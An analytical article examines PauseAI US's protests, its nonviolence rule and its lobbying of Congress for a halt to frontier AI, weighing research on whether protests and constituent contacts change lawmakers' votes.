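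Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest and ran a website calling for an AI moratorium, accepted that this was an honest mistake but objected to the corrected announcement. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) pointed out that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon's research agency on open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still banned customers from using its services to develop weapons. He also argued that the old policy had never prevented OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the military. The announcement did not mention any of this. Samin had warned Elmore on 31 January that the message might mislead people, and the day after the protest he spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the work involved.

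In *I made a mistake*, Elmore replied that she couldn't see what was deceptive apart from the error she had corrected. Another commenter thought the corrected text still misframed the policy, though not egregiously. Elmore conceded more to a reader named Jason, who said the announcement would have misled him but declined to judge her motives. She wrote that she knew the subject too well to realize people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. She later said she would have removed language that implied OpenAI was being hypocritical. But she rejected Samin's call for the EA community to set up ways to prevent such messages, because PauseAI US wasn't an EA organization.

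Samin was right that the corrected announcement was misleading. Elmore had less excuse after his warning, but carelessness explains the omission at least as well as intent to deceive. A small demand can win press coverage, but it also commits volunteers to details that most of them haven't checked.

The protest didn't keep OpenAI away from military clients. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that the company signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, which had wanted guarantees that its AI wouldn't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In 2024 Elmore had asked how anyone could know that OpenAI's next policy change wouldn't allow work on weapons. The deal makes her question look more reasonable, but it doesn't make the 2024 announcement accurate.

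### The rule against violence and lawbreaking

PauseAI US allows only lawful, nonviolent protest, and both sides agree that this rule caused the split with Kirchner and Reichstadter, the founders of Stop AI. *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), for which UnHerd interviewed Reichstadter, describes how the two men met through PauseAI and bonded over the civil resistance it ruled out. In that account, they seem to have left to pursue their own plan rather than been expelled by Elmore.

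According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers reported that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. According to Goldman, Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute where he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. His alleged conduct gave PauseAI US another reason to keep its distance, though it doesn't show that civil disobedience leads to violence.

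The rule offered less protection in April 2026, after the attempted firebombing of Altman's home. The 20-year-old suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier. PauseAI said that none of his messages there explicitly called for violence, although in December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore said that he had gone no further in the onboarding process and had never held an official role, and that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. Vetting volunteers can keep a dangerous person out of a local group without limiting who reads the public chat.

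Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the AI Panic newsletter, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. She acknowledged that Elmore has never called for it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment and, at the margins, lead to extreme behavior. One suspect's history isn't enough to establish whether the rhetoric or the lack of a political response matters more.

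In about September 2026, PauseAI Global publicly broke with Elmore over a broader idea of nonviolence. Its chief executive told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership" and that attacking people's character conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence. In the LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, several people thought treating criticism of character as violence was absurd. Others objected to Elmore's call for "Nuremberg" trials of AI company employees, which her defenders considered a demand for lawful justice. One volunteer had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because the whole movement seemed to approve of Elmore's hostility.

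The split could make recruiting harder for American groups. Even leaders who have never insulted anyone now have to explain why an organization with almost the same name has rejected theirs. PauseAI Global also wrote in its email that it looked forward to working with people in the United States, so the two organizations may compete for the same volunteers.

### Does peaceful protest change opinion?

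PauseAI's protest guide claims that protests often influence public opinion, voting and policy, that even one protester can have a big impact, and that only violent protests backfire. There is good evidence for the first claim. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied the conservative Tea Party movement's rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain reduced attendance in some places, which let the researchers separate the effect of a large rally from that of already having many local supporters. Areas with good weather later had a stronger movement and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively.

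*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) examined Black-led protests in the 1960s. Nonviolent protests, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked them, drew attention to civil rights and increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties. When protesters used violence, news coverage shifted toward crime and disorder, and white voters moved toward the Republicans.

These results support Elmore's rule against violence, but both movements were far larger than hers. The Tea Party study found benefits from higher turnout, which is little evidence that protesting alone works. The claim about backfiring is also too strong, since Insulate Britain's blockades were nonviolent and still unpopular.

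Protests against AI are still small, including those run by other organizations. On 20 October 2026, a new nonprofit, Irreplaceable, held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development, with rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, roughly as many as Elmore had brought to Meta three years earlier. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race among its partners, but not PauseAI US. Protests of this size probably reach more people through news coverage than on the street, and they give volunteers a reason to meet again.

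## How do volunteers approach lawmakers, and what are they told to say?

Most volunteers first contact lawmakers from home. By late 2024, according to PauseAI US (2024), De Simone was holding regular email- and letter-writing workshops on the organization's Discord server, each aimed at a particular event. On 5 March 2025, people anywhere in the country could join PauseAI US's *Nationwide Action Workshop*, an online session on how to contact Congress about AI safety. These sessions can be small; one about the proposed treaty drew 18 people.

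The next step is a meeting with a congressional office. De Simone wrote the *US Lobbying Guide*, published by the global PauseAI organization, for people who have never lobbied. Every American can approach at least three offices in Congress, one representative's and two senators'. De Simone advises volunteers to request a meeting four to six weeks ahead and to phone if two weeks pass without an answer. He recommends the Washington office over the local one, even if the meeting has to be online, because its staff handle policy, while local staff mostly help constituents with individual problems. Before the meeting, the volunteer looks up the member's committees, past bills and statements about AI.

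A volunteer will probably meet a staffer instead of the lawmaker. De Simone's sample meeting lasts half an hour: five minutes of introductions, ten on the problem, five on the request and ten for questions about the lawmaker's views and priorities. He suggests telling a personal story, such as a parent's fear for a child's future, and then naming something the lawmaker can do about it. The staffer usually can't commit to anything on the spot, so the volunteer sends a thank-you email immediately, writes again two weeks later and asks for another meeting after a month or more.

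### Three campaigns on particular laws

De Simone's workshops in 2024 included emails and calls to California legislators about SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill's opponents had also campaigned, and in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, one of them thanked the "experts, engineers, and activists" who had fought it.

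The largest campaign with a published count concerned federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. President Trump's budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck down in 2025. In May of that year, PauseAI US explained to supporters how to submit comments for the House record and what to tell their senators. It told callers to ask for a point of order under the Byrd Rule, which lets senators object to provisions that don't belong in a budget bill of this kind. A month later, it asked New Yorkers to call their governor in support of the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring the largest AI developers to have a safety plan.

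Supporters reported 500 calls against preemption. After the Senate vote, PauseAI US called the result "a tale of grassroots victory" in its newsletter. PauseAI, the global organization, credited "PauseAI volunteers and others", which is closer to the truth, since the Consumer Federation of America (2025) said that its members and many other people had also called. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the vote to opposition from a handful of Republicans worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Five hundred calls would average five per senator. They may have helped, but no senator is known to have cited them.

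Supporters of preemption tried again that winter through the annual defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill wasn't the best place for the measure.

### PauseCon, April 2026

PauseAI US combined these methods at PauseCon, its first national lobbying conference, held in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. The agenda in PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* set aside Saturday for arrivals and a group dinner, Sunday for training, Monday for meetings in Congress and a protest, and Tuesday for any meetings that didn't fit on Monday. De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 people, so they didn't have to do it themselves, which is often the hardest step for a beginner. When an office had no time to meet, volunteers dropped in to leave material and get the name of someone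 to contact later.

One attendee, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that also wants a treaty, had a fairly typical two days. On Monday the attendee went with a constituent to the office of Representative Robert Menendez of New Jersey, then joined other New Jersey residents at Senator Cory Booker's office, where nobody was available. On Tuesday the attendee joined a small group to meet a staffer for Senator Andy Kim, then went alone to meet two staffers for Representative Donald Norcross.

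The last meeting was at the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas, on behalf of a constituent who couldn't come. De Simone covered policy and the MIRI employee covered the dangers of AI. A vote delayed Escobar, who only had time to say hello. The attendee enjoyed working in pairs and thought the staffers had asked good questions, but found it hard to tell how well any meeting had gone, since staffers are supposed to be polite and make visitors feel heard. All these members were Democrats and had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled.

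The Monday protest was held on the lawn in front of the Capitol. PauseAI's Washington group had advertised it as permitted by the police and "peaceful, lawful, and respectful". A few passersby stopped to talk. The MIRI employee suspected that people in Washington see too many protests to notice another, but felt that this one had strengthened the volunteers' sense of belonging to a movement.

### What volunteers ask for

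At PauseCon, volunteers led with the most ambitious request and kept an existing bill as a compromise. Members of certain committees heard additional requests.

| Audience | Request |
|---|---|
| Every office, first | Support a global treaty halting frontier AI development |
| Every office, second | Make a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI |
| Every office, as a compromise | Support the AI Risk Evaluation Act |
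| Members of committees on foreign affairs and China | Hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty |
| Members of the commerce committees | Hold a hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation |
| Members of the Senate commerce committee | Push for a floor vote on the AI Risk Evaluation Act |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program. Some people at PauseCon thought it was solid regulation, while others saw it as a way to send a message. The MIRI employee had mixed feelings about the bill but mentioned it in the Norcross meeting.

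De Simone's published guide is more cautious. Its sample request is for a lawmaker to cosponsor a bill requiring outside testing, and it doesn't mention a treaty. A staffer can act on that request more easily, but a volunteer who asks only for testing does nothing to make a halt seem more normal, which is the main benefit PauseAI US expects from its lobbying.

Volunteers also learned answers to likely objections. If a staffer said that China would never stop, they could reply that China doesn't want to lose control of AI either and has said so publicly, and that the United States and the Soviet Union made agreements during the Cold War even though they were enemies. If the staffer doubted that anyone could enforce a halt, they could point out that advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain with only a few suppliers. As evidence of public support, they had polls and statements from public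 figures. De Simone printed a MIRI graphic showing statements by politicians of both parties, and said he wished he'd had it when he was preparing the volunteers' binders.

The answer on China shows that the two countries share an interest, but a government can want to keep control of AI without agreeing to stop developing it. The answer on verification is stronger for large training runs than for software improvements, which researchers could keep making during a pause. Polls may also impress lawmakers less than volunteers hope. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care about learning what the public thought.

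### "Treaty" or "multilateral agreement"?

The workshop's main advice was for volunteers to speak their true concerns "frankly and with courage". In 2024, De Simone had focused more on making the case palatable. He found that many offices had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and he recommended using concrete scenarios without jargon. He compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, which governments already regulate heavily, and described a Pause as "pro-safe innovation". He also argued that superintelligence was less like a weapon one country could use against another and more like a "doomsday device" that would destroy both.

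These two pieces of advice mostly fit together, since a volunteer can be frank about extinction without using jargon. They conflict when De Simone's guide suggests tailoring the issue to a member's interests. A volunteer who talks only about jobs to a member who cares about labor may get a friendlier hearing, but leaves out the fear that brought many volunteers to Washington. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, used by another group of AI safety advocates, tells volunteers not to change their message for each audience. It also advises them to begin with the scientists and other public figures who are worried, rather than their own claims.

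Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur and safety campaigner who spoke at PauseCon, disagreed with the organizers about wording and advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty is a specific legal instrument that the Senate has to approve. The MIRI employee later told De Simone that "treaty" fits on a sign, and that Leahy's distinction suited a think-tank expert better than a worried constituent.

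Leahy's point matters more to senators, who vote on treaties, than to representatives, who don't. His wording also covers agreements that don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But a volunteer who says "treaty" is unlikely to confuse a staffer about the basic request. Leahy's advice on tone was probably more useful. He said a staffer had asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". He answered that of course it would be dumb for the United States to pause alone, and that the two countries should negotiate as they would in a cold war. By his account, the staffer went from contemptuous to interested.

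### Polite meetings and public callouts

Elmore called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in her talk at PauseCon. But the lobbying workshop prepared volunteers for polite, professional conversations, and nobody there encouraged them to yell at people on social media. The MIRI employee noticed the mismatch but found little to criticize in the training.

Elmore herself takes a confrontational approach. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she replied "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. A week before PauseCon, she called Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the US government, a "traitor" and accused him of supporting a coup. On a podcast, Ball had considered a choice between the West Coast AI community usurping power from the government and the government "sort of taking over the world", and said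 he would ultimately side with the West Coast.

In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a mid-2026 interview with Elmore, Liron Shapira thought this reading was too harsh. Shapira is a member of PauseAI US and agrees with much of what Elmore says, but he objected to her guessing at people's motives in public. After Ball took a job at OpenAI, for example, she claimed he would have preferred Anthropic. She had no way of knowing this and admitted she was speculating. She told Shapira that the AI industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt, and that she wanted to make Ball examine himself and to take away some of his supporters. In a post that June, Elmore (2026) wrote that hesitating to correct people who build dangerous AI "would be to sell out the entire world for their comfort".

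It makes some sense to treat the two groups differently. A congressional staffer may be hearing about the danger for the first time, whereas Elmore believes that a safety researcher who joins Anthropic understands it and helps the company anyway. But in Washington the groups overlap. Ball went from government to a think tank and then to OpenAI, and staffers can read Elmore's posts before they meet her volunteers. No office is known to have refused a meeting because of the posts, and the documented harm is to her relations with other safety advocates, including PauseAI Global. The risk to her work with lawmakers has probably grown since she moved from San Francisco to Washington in 2026 to talk to officials herself. She told Shapira that protests at AI companies had become less of a focus than "quality contacts" with elected officials.

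### Does contact from constituents change votes?

When it advertised the March 2025 workshop, PauseAI US said research indicated that "even a handful of letters" to a congressional office could have an impact. The best experiments come from state legislatures. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a test in Michigan during a 2011 campaign for a school anti-bullying law. Bergan and a colleague randomly chose which legislators would get calls from constituents. A consulting firm phoned local residents, described the bill and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and the larger numbers worked no better.

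Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* reports an even larger effect from an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, where emails from constituents raised support for smoke-free workplace bills by about 20 points. Legislators received only about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research on the EA Forum. But a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, while a member of Congress may get that many messages in a week. Bergan also expects weaker effects on well-publicized, polarizing issues, and a treaty to halt AI is a far more divisive request than a bill against bullying.

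Meetings have less experimental support. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures, none of which found a significant effect. In the one most relevant to PauseAI US, a disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate briefed legislators in person about bills to help veterans. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he covered, compared with 16.3% in the control group. When an employee of the legislature gave the same kind of briefing, support rose by about four points after adjustment for differences between the bills.

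The veteran, however, offered expertise and was not each legislator's constituent. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This supports sending volunteers to their own representatives rather than having De Simone make the case alone. It gives less support to meetings like the one at Escobar's office, where two outsiders spoke for an absent constituent. In a survey cited in *Writing Your Representatives*, senior congressional staff also rated visits from constituents above personal letters, and both above lobbyists and form letters, though staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters.

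PauseAI US counts 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. The meetings presumably include those with staff, since volunteers seldom see the member. The number is still far higher than the 16 congressional offices De Simone had spoken to by November 2024. The count of calls and emails may be too low, because the organization has relied on callers to report what they did. Even so, 5,000 messages would be only about nine for each of the 535 members of Congress.

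*Writing Your Representatives* roughly estimates that it takes 2.2 million messages to change the outcome of one vote in Congress, with a plausible range of 810,000 to 17 million. By that estimate, 5,000 messages have about a 0.25% chance of changing one outcome. The estimate extrapolates from only two state experiments and leaves out any influence on what politicians are willing to discuss.

### Has any lawmaker changed position?

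The closest thing to a success at PauseCon came from a local organizer who said he had pestered his representative's office for weeks until it "got on board". Nobody else can check whether this meant a public commitment or a friendlier conversation, because the representative isn't named and there is no account of what the office agreed to.

A volunteer in Pittsburgh has described a similar effort outside PauseAI US in more detail. He founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026 and spends two to six hours a week on it. The local League of Women Voters and musicians' union joined early, but recruitment then slowed. He had expected to need at least 15 member organizations before a congressional office would take him seriously, but found that a few were enough.

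The first staffer the founder met was already worried about extinction and had been urging his boss, a member of Congress, to take it more seriously. The member kept answering that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority. The founder asked for work toward a treaty and for a nonbinding resolution in favor of one. He then sent the office news and analysis, which led to a second meeting with the staffer who covers AI. The office has stayed in touch, but the founder says no law or public statement has come of it. The member's answer supports Elmore's belief that politicians are waiting to hear from voters. It also suggests that a small coalition can get a meeting more easily than it can persuade the member that voters care.

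ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers, reports more definite results. According to *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, one in three of the lawmakers the group briefed took a public stance afterward, despite warnings that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI's own advocates gave those briefings, and some of the lawmakers may already have been sympathetic.

Senator Bernie Sanders is the most prominent convert in Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. On 23 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The ban covers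 systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill is closer to Elmore's demand than the AI Risk Evaluation Act is, but its pause could end once American regulators were ready, without a global agreement.

Elmore told Shapira that Sanders had clearly been affected by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. She doesn't attribute his position to her volunteers. PauseAI US held launch events for the book in about four American cities, but there is no public evidence that its members influenced Sanders or Casar.

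*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Its supporters include current employees of leading AI companies, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for such companies, but their employees can warn Congress from inside the industry, which her volunteers cannot do.
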